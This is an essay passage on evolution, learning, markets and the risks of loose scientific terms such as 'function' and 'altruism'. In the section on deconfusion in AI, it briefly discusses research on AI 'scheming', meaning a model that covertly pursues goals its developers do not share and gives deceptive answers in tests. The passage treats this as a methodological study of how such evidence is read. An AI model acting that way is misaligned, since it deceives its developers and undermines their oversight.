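Iacovacci proposes a different comparison. He treats each mutation as a natural experiment, in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring receives the treatment. In the example, the mutation lowers fitness from 4 to 1, so its effect is −3. He then splits the change in mean fitness into two parts:

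Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄

The first term is the rise that Fisher's theorem predicts. In the second, τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a parent's offspring, where offspring that don't mutate contribute zero. The full equation is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Here the variance is 1.29, so the first term is 0.68. τ is a tenth of −3, or −0.3, for the fittest variant and zero for the others, so the second term is −0.13. Mean fitness therefore rises from 1.9 to about 2.45. Without mutation it would have reached 2.58.

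This usefully gives the second term of the Price equation a causal meaning, but it depends on strong assumptions, including a stable environment, asexual reproduction and fitness that doesn't depend on other individuals. It also works best in very large populations. Iacovacci says that natural selection retains mutations whose effects aren't harmful, but in a finite population most mutations die out by chance, even among those that are helpful. Also, someone still has to draw an inference from a natural experiment. For example, if a storm destroys one of two identical bridges, an engineer has to compare them to learn from it.

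Neither formula includes foresight. A variant that would be useful in next century's climate still disappears if it leaves too few offspring now. Bayes' rule only revises beliefs, and planning requires a separate procedure. Even a perfect match between the two formulas would therefore not show that evolution can plan.

### How evolution might learn

Learning theory explains how a system that improves by small steps can acquire knowledge from past experience and use it to direct later behaviour. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) go beyond the replicator equation and argue that evolution can do something similar, because evolution shapes how organisms develop, and development determines how a random mutation affects the body.

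Leg length is an example of how this could work. Suppose each front leg can have any of ten lengths, and separate genes control the left and the right. Only ten of the 100 combinations have matching legs, and a mutation in one gene makes a matched animal lame. If a single gene comes to control both legs, every mutation in it produces a matching pair. Mutations are as random as before, but evolution now searches 10 combinations instead of 100, a reduction of about 3.3 bits. If the animals later move to deep snow and evolve longer legs than any of their ancestors had, the legs will still match. The shared gene encodes a regularity from past environments that also applies in the new one, which is much of what we mean when we say that someone has learned a rule.

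It needs no foresight. The shared gene spreads because matching legs helped earlier animals, and it would be a handicap if the descendants did better with one large claw and one small one. A student who has learned a rule from past examples also risks finding that it doesn't fit new ones. According to the University of Southampton, where Watson works, the claim is that evolution can show some of the same intelligent behaviours as learning systems, including neural networks. Nothing in the argument implies that these behaviours include imagining a design and rejecting it before building it. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) goes further and suggests that evolution may have started off blind but has got smarter over a couple of billion years.

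In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what evolution could learn in a reasonable time. He treated an organism as a rule for responding to conditions, and compared it with an ideal rule for its environment. At each step, mutation offers a limited number of alternative rules, and natural selection favours one that performs well on average. A class of rules is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal in a feasible number of steps and trials. Evolution is more restricted than a student who can look at each mistake, because natural selection responds only to total performance.

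Suppose a cell should ideally make a protein only when signals A, B and C are all present, and each signal is present half the time, independently of the others. A cell that makes the protein whenever A is present is right in 5/8 of cases. One that requires both A and B is right in 7/8, and one that requires all three is always right. Each step toward the ideal brings a reward, so evolution can find this rule.

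Now suppose there are 20 signals, and the ideal is to make the protein when an odd number of a particular ten are present. A cell that tracks any wrong set, even nine of the ten, is right only half the time, the same as a cell that guesses, so its performance doesn't indicate which of about a million possible sets is correct. A student who saw the signals and the right answer in a few dozen cases could work out the set with simple algebra. Valiant showed that everything evolvable is also learnable, but some learnable things are not evolvable. Limits on learning are therefore also limits on evolution, but evolution can't necessarily discover everything a brain or a computer can.

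Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, defines intelligence still more broadly, as competence in reaching goals in any problem space. The space might contain positions in a maze, patterns of gene activity or possible shapes of a body. His group studied tadpoles whose eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. Many still became frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths to roughly the right places. Levin's definition is close to Flint's idea of an optimizing system, and both have the advantage that one can test them by disturbing the system.

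An embryo does well on such a test, but a lineage is harder to judge. Insects, birds and bats evolved wings separately, which looks like reaching one goal by several routes. Yet when fish colonize dark caves, their descendants often lose their eyes, so sight can't have been a fixed goal. If the goal is instead whatever leaves the most offspring in the present environment, then every surviving lineage has succeeded to some extent, and calling it a goal adds nothing to the concept of fitness. Levin's definition also doesn't imply breadth. An embryo that is very good at making a face may be unable to solve any other problem, so it could get a very low score for universal intelligence.

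### Powerful but stupid

In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes natural selection and intelligence as two special cases of optimization. He calls this an approximation, since neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions. However, he considers evolution stupid because his definition of intelligence requires efficiency.

Yudkowsky's evidence in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) is how long genes take to spread. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage to individuals that also have gene A, and none to others. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so a new copy has about a 0.1% chance of spreading to the whole population. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. The genes for the parts of a complicated organ therefore tend to spread one after another, each taking hundreds or thousands of generations.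 A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He writes "evolutions" in the plural because adaptations don't pass between lineages, so a better venom that evolves in snakes doesn't spread to foxes.

The products of natural selection are so impressive partly because it has had so long. Suppose life has had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Random guessing with that many attempts would typically achieve about 146 bits, enough to specify only 73 letters of DNA. Natural selection has done far better because it keeps partial successes. If each correct letter in a stretch of 100 helps on its own, it takes at most 300 single-letter changes to find them all, compared with about 10⁶⁰ guesses at the whole stretch. A fair contest would give human engineers the same time and number of experiments. Nobody can run one, but if Yudkowsky is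 right about efficiency, the engineers would get much further. Yudkowsky concedes in *Optimization* (2008) that people can't yet build a butterfly but says they are catching up fast.

A reader objected that calculating the progress of one gene is like judging a brain by a single dendrite, a branch of a nerve cell. Many genes can spread at the same time. If a hundred do so over 768 generations, the population gains an improvement about every eight generations. This makes evolution look considerably faster, but it doesn't apply to genes that must spread one after another.

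The more serious reply is that evolution improves its own means of search. Sexual reproduction combines useful genes that arose in different individuals, shared genetic control of the legs makes more mutations useful, and brains can learn within a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes gene frequencies once. If those updates count as part of evolution's search, evolution is no longer slow. But then Henry Ford's cars are also products of evolution, and human engineers can't outperform it because everything they make counts as its work too. To compare evolution with human engineers, we have to credit natural selection with building the brain but not with what the brain invents.

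With that boundary in place, much of Yudkowsky's disagreement with Watson and Szathmáry disappears, because a process can learn even if it does so slowly and wastefully. They may still disagree about how far evolution has improved its own search, but biologists could measure this by comparing how often random mutations are useful in organisms that develop in different ways. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* sets out a plan to measure how long engineers take to match and then double the performance of evolved designs for tasks such as storing energy. That would show which designs are better, but not how efficiently evolution and engineers found them.

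*evolution is dumb and slow right* replies to people who think evolution is a bad algorithm that they could replace with a better one. It accepts that evolution is dumb and slow, but objects that evolution is a physical process and not just code running inside a computer. A simulation includes only the effects its designer thought to include, while any physical effect can influence whether a real organism survives. Evolution may therefore find uses for a chemical that a clever designer never considered.

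Sometimes natural selection doesn't optimize at all. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* that gene version A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Male side-blotched lizards have such a cycle. Aggressive orange-throated males displace blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated males. The frequencies of the three types rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The replicator equation still applies at every step, but the types can't be ranked from worst to best, so selection can't be moving toward a best one.

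Some people argue that human-level AI must be achievable because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, and engineers have foresight. Shulman and Bostrom object that we would find intelligent life in our planet's past however hard it was to evolve. Whether it arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, every observer lives on a planet where it arose. So the fact that it happened here is poor evidence about how easy it was, and calculating how slowly genes spread doesn't show how lucky our ancestors were. Shulman and Bostrom look for better evidence in the timing of evolutionary steps and in abilities that evolved more than once.

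### Markets

The replicator equation also applies to money. Suppose Ann thinks rain tomorrow is 80% likely, and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Each splits £100 between rain and no rain according to those probabilities, so Ann bets £80 on rain and Bob bets £40. The winning bets share the £200 pot in proportion to their size. If it rains, Ann gets £133 and Bob gets £67. Likewise, if exactly one of them has the right odds, Bayes' rule would raise the probability that it is Ann from 1/2 to 2/3. If they bet again in the same way, 67% of the money will be on rain instead of 60%, though neither has changed their mind.

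Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* lists this among several parallels, in which a trader's wealth corresponds to the frequency of a gene version and profit to a difference in fitness. The match with Bayes' rule is exact only if people bet in certain ways. Real traders add and withdraw money, copy one another and revise their opinions, so the market's forecast may be better or worse than the formula implies.

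Even in the example, Ann and Bob had to form their own opinions about the weather. Gwern calls a competitive market a "weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers to buy and sell and arrives at a price, but someone has to come up with the offers. A company can hire a contractor to clean its offices, but the contractor then decides who cleans what and when without holding an auction among the cleaners. Most firms plan internally, often with software that solves problems involving millions of variables.

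This argument doesn't quite settle whether a market is intelligent. A brain can think even though no single nerve cell does, so a whole can be intelligent without any one part being intelligent. But the parts of a market are people, who are far more capable than nerve cells. Finding out what the market adds would require comparing the same people with and without it, as one compares a room with and without the tidying robot. Prices might add a lot, because they let a baker respond to a failed harvest abroad without hearing about it. It would still be a mistake to credit the market with a design that an engineer drew.

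In Gwern's own account, a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, evaluates the results of a fast inner process, such as a brain or a company's planning department. The outer process learns very little from each case, because a firm's survival or failure gives at most one bit of feedback on millions of decisions. The inner process can trace results to particular decisions, so it learns much faster. In one simple balancing task, a method that built a model of its surroundings succeeded after as few as ten attempts, while methods that only reinforce successful behaviour can struggle to succeed within 10,000.

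The fast process may optimize for the wrong thing. In a DeepMind experiment with a capture-the-flag video game, 30 agents learned quickly from points they received during play, such as for taking a flag. But an agent could collect points and still lose the match, so an outer process replaced agents that did badly in matches with altered copies of better ones. This adjusted how much each kind of point counted in an agent's learning. Similarly, a company that tracks daily users can increase that number for years, but eventually it has to make a profit or find someone to cover its losses.

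The two-level account carries over well to the question of when to trust a quick internal measure, but less well to what happens over many generations. Firms' improvements don't accumulate as genes do, mainly because firms can't be copied exactly, as the DeepMind agents could. A rich trader has more influence on prices than a poor one, but trade doesn't replicate traders, so the rich trader may have no successors who resemble them.

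In other respects, the comparison with genes understates what markets can do. Yudkowsky imagines Ford having to build one car, sell it and use the proceeds to buy parts for 1.01 cars, growing only as fast as a gene with a 1% advantage spreads. Reaching a million cars would take nearly 1,400 rounds. The real Ford could raise money from investors who expected the business to succeed, and competitors could copy his methods. Both depend on human foresight, which natural selection lacks.

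Bankruptcy shows only that a firm couldn't pay its debts, although Gwern describes the outer process as operating on ground truth. A polluting factory may survive because the pollution harms other people, and a monopoly may survive without serving its customers well. The gene version that got into 90% of eggs and sperm also spread while killing much of the population. A firm's survival is evidence that it is good at surviving in its market. To infer that it is good for anyone else, we also need to know who gave something up for it to succeed, and whether they had a choice.

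## Do loose terms cause mistakes, and do narrow ones prevent them?

When a firm has outlasted its rivals, people easily conclude that it must also be good for its customers. Those who want narrow definitions of words such as "fitness", "optimization" and "intelligence" hope to prevent this kind of slide. Their case rests on four premises:

1. One word covers several properties.
2. People who have established one of the properties tend to infer another.
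3. The inference fails in cases that matter.
4. A narrow definition would stop the inference at an acceptable cost.

Two disputes in biology provide evidence on all four. Each involved a word with at least two technical senses, and each has lasted long enough to show whether better definitions helped.

### How much of the human genome is functional?

In September 2012 ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, announced that it could assign a "biochemical function" to 80% of the genome. According to *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014), the news media gave considerable coverage to reports that ENCODE had disproved the existence of large amounts of junk DNA, which does nothing for the organism.

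ENCODE had mapped the DNA that cells copy into RNA, the places where regulatory proteins attach, and features of the packaging around DNA. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) explains that a region counted as functional if it appeared on any of these maps. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* reports that the project drew on 147 cell types, and that one event in one cell type was enough for a region to count.

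A test this generous can produce a high figure even if many of the events are accidents. Suppose every stretch of DNA has a 1% chance of giving a stray signal in each cell type, independently of the others. Across 147 cell types, 77% of stretches would give at least one signal (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁷). ENCODE's real signals were far from random, but a cell can do something regularly without benefiting from it.

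Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that less than 10% of the genome shows the effects of purifying selection, the form of natural selection that removes harmful mutations. If 80% were functional, they argued, at least 70% of the genome would have to keep its function indefinitely without natural selection. That is hard to believe. At the normal rate of copying errors, a 1,000-base stretch picks up a mutation roughly every 100,000 generations. If people with damaged copies have as many children as anyone else, the damage builds up, and any function that depends on the exact sequence is eventually lost.

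The two sides meant different things by "function". *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) distinguishes what a piece of DNA does (its causal-role activity) from the reason it exists (its selected-effect function). For example, a car's hood can injure a pedestrian, but that is not what a hood is for. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, common in medical writing, of treating all DNA that doesn't code for proteins as junk. Biologists had known for decades that some of it switches genes on and off.

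The first three premises hold up well here. "Function" has two senses, many people moved from one to the other, and the move failed on the question that made the news. The fourth premise holds up less well, because ENCODE's 2012 paper defined a functional element fairly exactly, as a segment that encodes a defined product or shows a reproducible biochemical signature. Readers still drew the wrong conclusion because the word "functional" suggested something stronger. In Carnap's terms, the explication was exact but not similar enough to the concept it replaced.

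The narrower definition hasn't produced a single agreed number either. Comparisons with related species put 3–15% of the genome, or about 90 million to 450 million bases, under purifying selection, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. The higher estimates tend to come from methods that also detect fast-evolving sequences that are still under some constraint. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) defined function differently, by the effects of altering the DNA. It combined 22 kinds of evidence to estimate the probability that each position is functional. That probability was above 0.5 for 33.3% of the genome, and a higher cut-off, such as 0.9, could only lower that share.

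Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE's finding by questioning how geneticists detect natural selection. Geneticists judge whether selection has preserved a sequence by comparing it with DNA they assume to be useless, often the remains of transposons (stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome). If the transposon remains and another sequence have both changed at 20% of their positions since two species separated, the other sequence looks unpreserved. But if truly useless DNA would have changed at 25%, selection has partly preserved both. Mattick and Dinger call the usual reasoning circular, and add that regulatory DNA can change much more than protein-coding DNA and still work.

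The critics are right that the method needs a good standard of comparison, but transposon remains aren't the only one. *Genomic indicators of gene function* cites studies in which much of the genome also resembles positions inside genes where any of the four DNA letters gives the same protein. These findings weaken the charge of circularity, though they don't show that every poorly preserved sequence is useless.

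ENCODE responded by putting less weight on the total. In 2014 Manolis Kellis and other members of the project compared biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence of function, and said their maps were far more important than any interim estimate of the functional share. By 2020, in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, the project was counting molecular products and "biochemical activities with mechanistic roles" in regulating genes. An activity now has to play some role, but natural selection still need not have preserved it. That suits a medical researcher who wants to know which DNA turns on a gene in a diseased liver, whatever that DNA's evolutionary history.

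Separating the senses therefore removes most of the apparent contradiction between 80% and 10%, leaving the smaller factual question of how much of the poorly preserved DNA makes any difference to the organism.

### Altruism and group selection

Evolutionary biologists have had an exact definition of altruism since 1964, when William Hamilton classified social behaviour by how it affects the lifetime reproduction of the actor and the recipient. Altruism lowers the actor's number of offspring and raises the recipient's. If both gain, the behaviour is mutually beneficial. In *Social semantics* (2007), West, Griffin and Gardner argued that later authors had used the word in so many other ways that biologists were arguing where they had no real disagreement, and sometimes only appeared to agree.

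Robert Trivers introduced the term "reciprocal altruism" in 1971 for animals that take turns helping each other. If an animal gains more from the returned favours over its lifetime than it loses by helping, the behaviour isn't altruism by Hamilton's definition. Other biologists called a behaviour "weakly altruistic" if it leaves the actor worse off than the other members of its group.

Suppose two animals share a burrow and would have one offspring each if neither helped. Helping costs the helper 0.2 offspring and produces a benefit of 0.6, which the two share equally. If only one helps, it has 1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 offspring and its partner has 1.3. The helper's behaviour is weakly altruistic because it has fewer offspring than its partner, but it still has more than if it hadn't helped. If the partner also helps, the animal has 1.4 offspring by helping and 1.3 by not helping. Helping is therefore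 not a sacrifice in either case, and natural selection can favour it even between strangers.

West and colleagues think this confusion misled people who study human cooperation. In 2000, the economist Herbert Gintis published a model of people who cooperate and punish those who don't, and said self-interest couldn't justify such behaviour. But in the model, a cooperator's whole group, including the cooperator, is more likely to survive. Other researchers later claimed that standard evolutionary theory couldn't explain human cooperation, though their models also seem to rely on benefits to the individual.

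"Group selection" caused similar trouble. In the 1960s, it meant that groups whose members held back from breeding would outlast groups that exhausted their food. John Maynard Smith showed in 1976 that this fails if more than about one migrant per group succeeds in breeding elsewhere. The term now also covers a newer theory about temporary groups whose members contribute to a shared breeding population. West and colleagues say this theory is mathematically identical to kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives. They think its success has made the older theory seem more credible than it should, particularly in microbiology and agronomy. They give examples of people confusing the two theories, but they don't measure how often this happens or how many people would have made the same mistake without the shared term.

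They also acknowledge that their own definitions can be hard to apply. Many bacteria release molecules that collect iron, which helps every cell nearby, including the one that made them. Whether this is altruistic depends on its net effect on the producer over its lifetime, which is hard to measure. Biologists have nevertheless predicted how much of these molecules bacteria should make under different conditions, and tested the predictions, without deciding whether to call it altruism.

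### Did agreed terms end the dispute?

Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, found that the controversy over kin and multilevel selection had barely subsided and that debates over terms were helping to keep it going. Multilevel selection, the modern view that natural selection can act on individuals and groups at once, had no generally accepted formal theory.

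Better terms might still have ended the dispute if everyone had adopted them, but some of the disagreement isn't about words. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, says both sides accept that kin selection occurs. What divides them is how much Hamilton's framework explains. Its central rule is that natural selection favours a social trait when

rb − c > 0

where c is the cost to the actor, b the benefit to the recipient and r their relatedness. In the most general version, b and c are statistics calculated from the whole population's actual reproduction. Birch compares this version to the rule that a candidate wins a US presidential election by getting more than 269 electoral votes. It is always correct, but it doesn't predict the result or say what caused it. He thinks it is still useful for sorting explanations, since it shows, for instance, that natural selection can favour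 a costly trait only if something makes r positive.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, denies that all group selection is kin selection and says that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. Birch says all sides agree that the general version is mathematically correct. Both statements can be true if they concern different versions of the rule. Suppose helping has a cost c of 1 and gives the partner a benefit b of 1.5, and relatedness r is ½. Then rb − c is −0.25, so helping should decline. But if two helpers who meet each gain a further 2, helping spreads. With r at ½, even a rare helper meets another about half the time, so the bonus is worth about 1 on average, which is more than the shortfall of 0.25. The general version gives the right answer because it recalculates b and c with the bonus included, so people are using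 the name "Hamilton's rule" for two different calculations.

The latest evidence comes from *Beyond formal equivalence*, in which Martins and Nomura (2026) review 94 studies, classified by one of them. Of the 68 that discussed whether the two theories are equivalent, 12 said yes without qualification, three said no, and 53 gave a qualified answer, such as that the mathematics is the same but the explanations differ, or that it depends on the case. Martins and Nomura think disagreement may persist because authors use similar terms while answering different questions. One may be asking which things natural selection acts on, and another which things have adaptations. A dictionary of agreed terms would help such authors notice the difference, but it wouldn't settle which question matters more.

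Both disputes support the claim that loose terms cause mistakes, but the people who documented them were looking for confusion. Nobody has counted how often biologists used "function" or "altruism" loosely without making a mistake.

### The case for deconfusion in AI

In a November 2018 update on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plans, Soares argued for clearer concepts in AI. He described much of the institute's work as "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example was infinity, which confused him at the age of ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians in 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

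A definition can stop a bad inference. Georg Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if one can pair off their members. Adding eight objects to an infinite numbered list therefore doesn't change its size, because one can number the new objects 1 to 8 and add eight to every old number. If infinity plus 8 is still infinity, one might subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0, but Cantor's definition doesn't supply a subtraction that would cancel the infinities.

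Soares thought conversations about AI risk had improved in a similar way. In the late 1990s, he said, even serious people said things that now sound confused, such as that intelligence is an incoherent concept or that the economy is already superintelligent. He also thought people could pass on clear concepts to others who could never have invented them.

Mathematics is a favourable case for exact definitions, however, because Cantor could prove theorems from his without checking whether anything in nature matched it. A definition of "optimizer" can be just as exact and still fit real networks badly, as with the chess network that looked ahead but didn't use its own evaluations. The institute also announced in the same update that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because the results might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Unpublished concepts couldn't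 clear up much confusion outside the institute.

More recent papers describe confusions closer to the ENCODE case. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into an animal's signs, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that people may be making similar mistakes with AI. A model that gives a deceptive answer in a test may have a lasting hidden goal, or it may be following a prompt to pursue a goal at all costs. If "scheming" covers both, evidence that a model followed its prompt will look like evidence of a lasting hidden goal. To tell the two apart, researchers have to run the test without the prompt as well as define their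 terms carefully.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the term "AGI" because a shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories can both announce that they are building AGI when one means a system that learns efficiently and the other means a system that does profitable work.

### Precision too soon

An early definition can also commit a field to the wrong concept. In the late eighteenth century, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that oxygen makes acids acidic, and named it from the Greek for "acid-former". His account was clear and testable, but hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. Many chemists assumed it contained some they hadn't yet extracted, until Humphry Davy argued in 1810 that chlorine, which they had taken for an oxygen compound, was an element. If they had kept grouping acids loosely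 by taste and reactions, they would have had less reason to look for the missing oxygen.

Inclusive fitness has a less drastic version of this problem. Birch agrees with critics that Hamilton's concept makes sense for an individual only if each animal's reproductive success can be divided into separate amounts caused by different helpers. Suppose two ants save a nest that neither could have saved alone, which lets the colony raise ten more young. Crediting all ten to each ant counts them twice, and any other division is arbitrary. Birch thinks such divisions are approximately possible when natural selection is weak in a particular way, so he would keep the concept and state its limits.

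Sciences have made great progress with vague terms. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that no definition of "species" had satisfied all naturalists, though every naturalist "knows vaguely what he means" by it. Geneticists began mapping genes along chromosomes in the 1910s, decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. They generally assumed that the unit that affects a trait was also the unit that mutates and the unit that chromosomes exchange. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer's experiments on a virus that infects bacteria showed that these units have different sizes, and he gave each its own name. Nobody could have chosen the right distinctions in 1910, because they depended on experiments that the loose concept helped inspire.

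Usage is also hard to change. Most biologists still say "gene", and two of Benzer's three terms, "muton" and "recon", have nearly disappeared. West and colleagues would like "reciprocity" to replace "reciprocal altruism", but they don't expect that after so many years. If only half of a field adopts a new definition, the word gains another sense.

Someone who fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic might answer that researchers can't wait forty years for the right experiments. That is a good reason to work on concepts early, but an equally good reason not to commit everyone to a single concept. If every laboratory monitored its models only for search, for example, they would all miss the kind of controller that worried Demski.

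### Banning, numbering and measuring

In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky recommended trying to do without a troublesome word before defining it. The name comes from a party game in which players describe something without using the most obvious words for it. Two people may argue about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. If neither may say "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they find that they agree.

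The remark about the economy can also be restated without the word "superintelligent". It might mean that the economy produces things no single person could make, which is true, or that the economy can form a plan and carry it out against opposition, which doesn't follow from the first. ENCODE would have misled fewer people, though with a less striking headline, if it had announced that 80% of the genome takes part in some biochemical event in at least one type of cell.

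A ban on a word lasts only as long as a conversation, though, and the replacement may still be ambiguous. If biologists replace "altruistic" with "costly to the actor", they still have to say over what period and compared with whom, and leaving those unstated caused the original confusion.

The philosopher David Chalmers developed a related test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a part of the original dispute on which they still disagree. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal. When they disagree about what a thing is, they can give each meaning a number. Helping in the burrow is then altruism₂ (it leaves the actor worse off than its partner) but not altruism₁ (it lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction), and both sides can accept this. Chalmers allows that some basic disputes may survive the test because nobody has simpler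 words for restating them.

Numbering a term's senses suits a scientific literature better than banning the term, since readers who never meet can use the same numbers. But it works only if the numbers mark the difference people are arguing about. Biologists already number two kinds of multilevel selection. In the first, groups affect how well their individual members reproduce, while in the second, whole groups survive or multiply at different rates. Martins and Nomura found 56 classifiable studies that mainly asked what natural selection acts on, with 25 of each kind and six that mixed the two. Among the 21 that mainly asked which things have adaptations, there were nine of each kind and three mixed. Knowing the number therefore doesn't tell a reader which question an author is asking.

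The strictest way to narrow a term is to replace it with a measured quantity. Instead of calling DNA "functional", a geneticist can report the share of the genome under purifying selection, or the share that a given protein attaches to in liver cells. Other people can then check the figure and find out why two figures differ. But a measurement still depends on choices, such as the cut-off of 0.5 or the DNA used for comparison. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are both exact, but people still disagree about which one better reflects the model's ability.

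A quantity can also replace only the part of a concept that someone knows how to measure. This is enough for a drug company that wants to know where a protein attaches to DNA, but not for a laboratory that wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, because researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. Until they do, numbered senses are probably better, since they keep the possible meanings separate without requiring anyone to decide which one is real.
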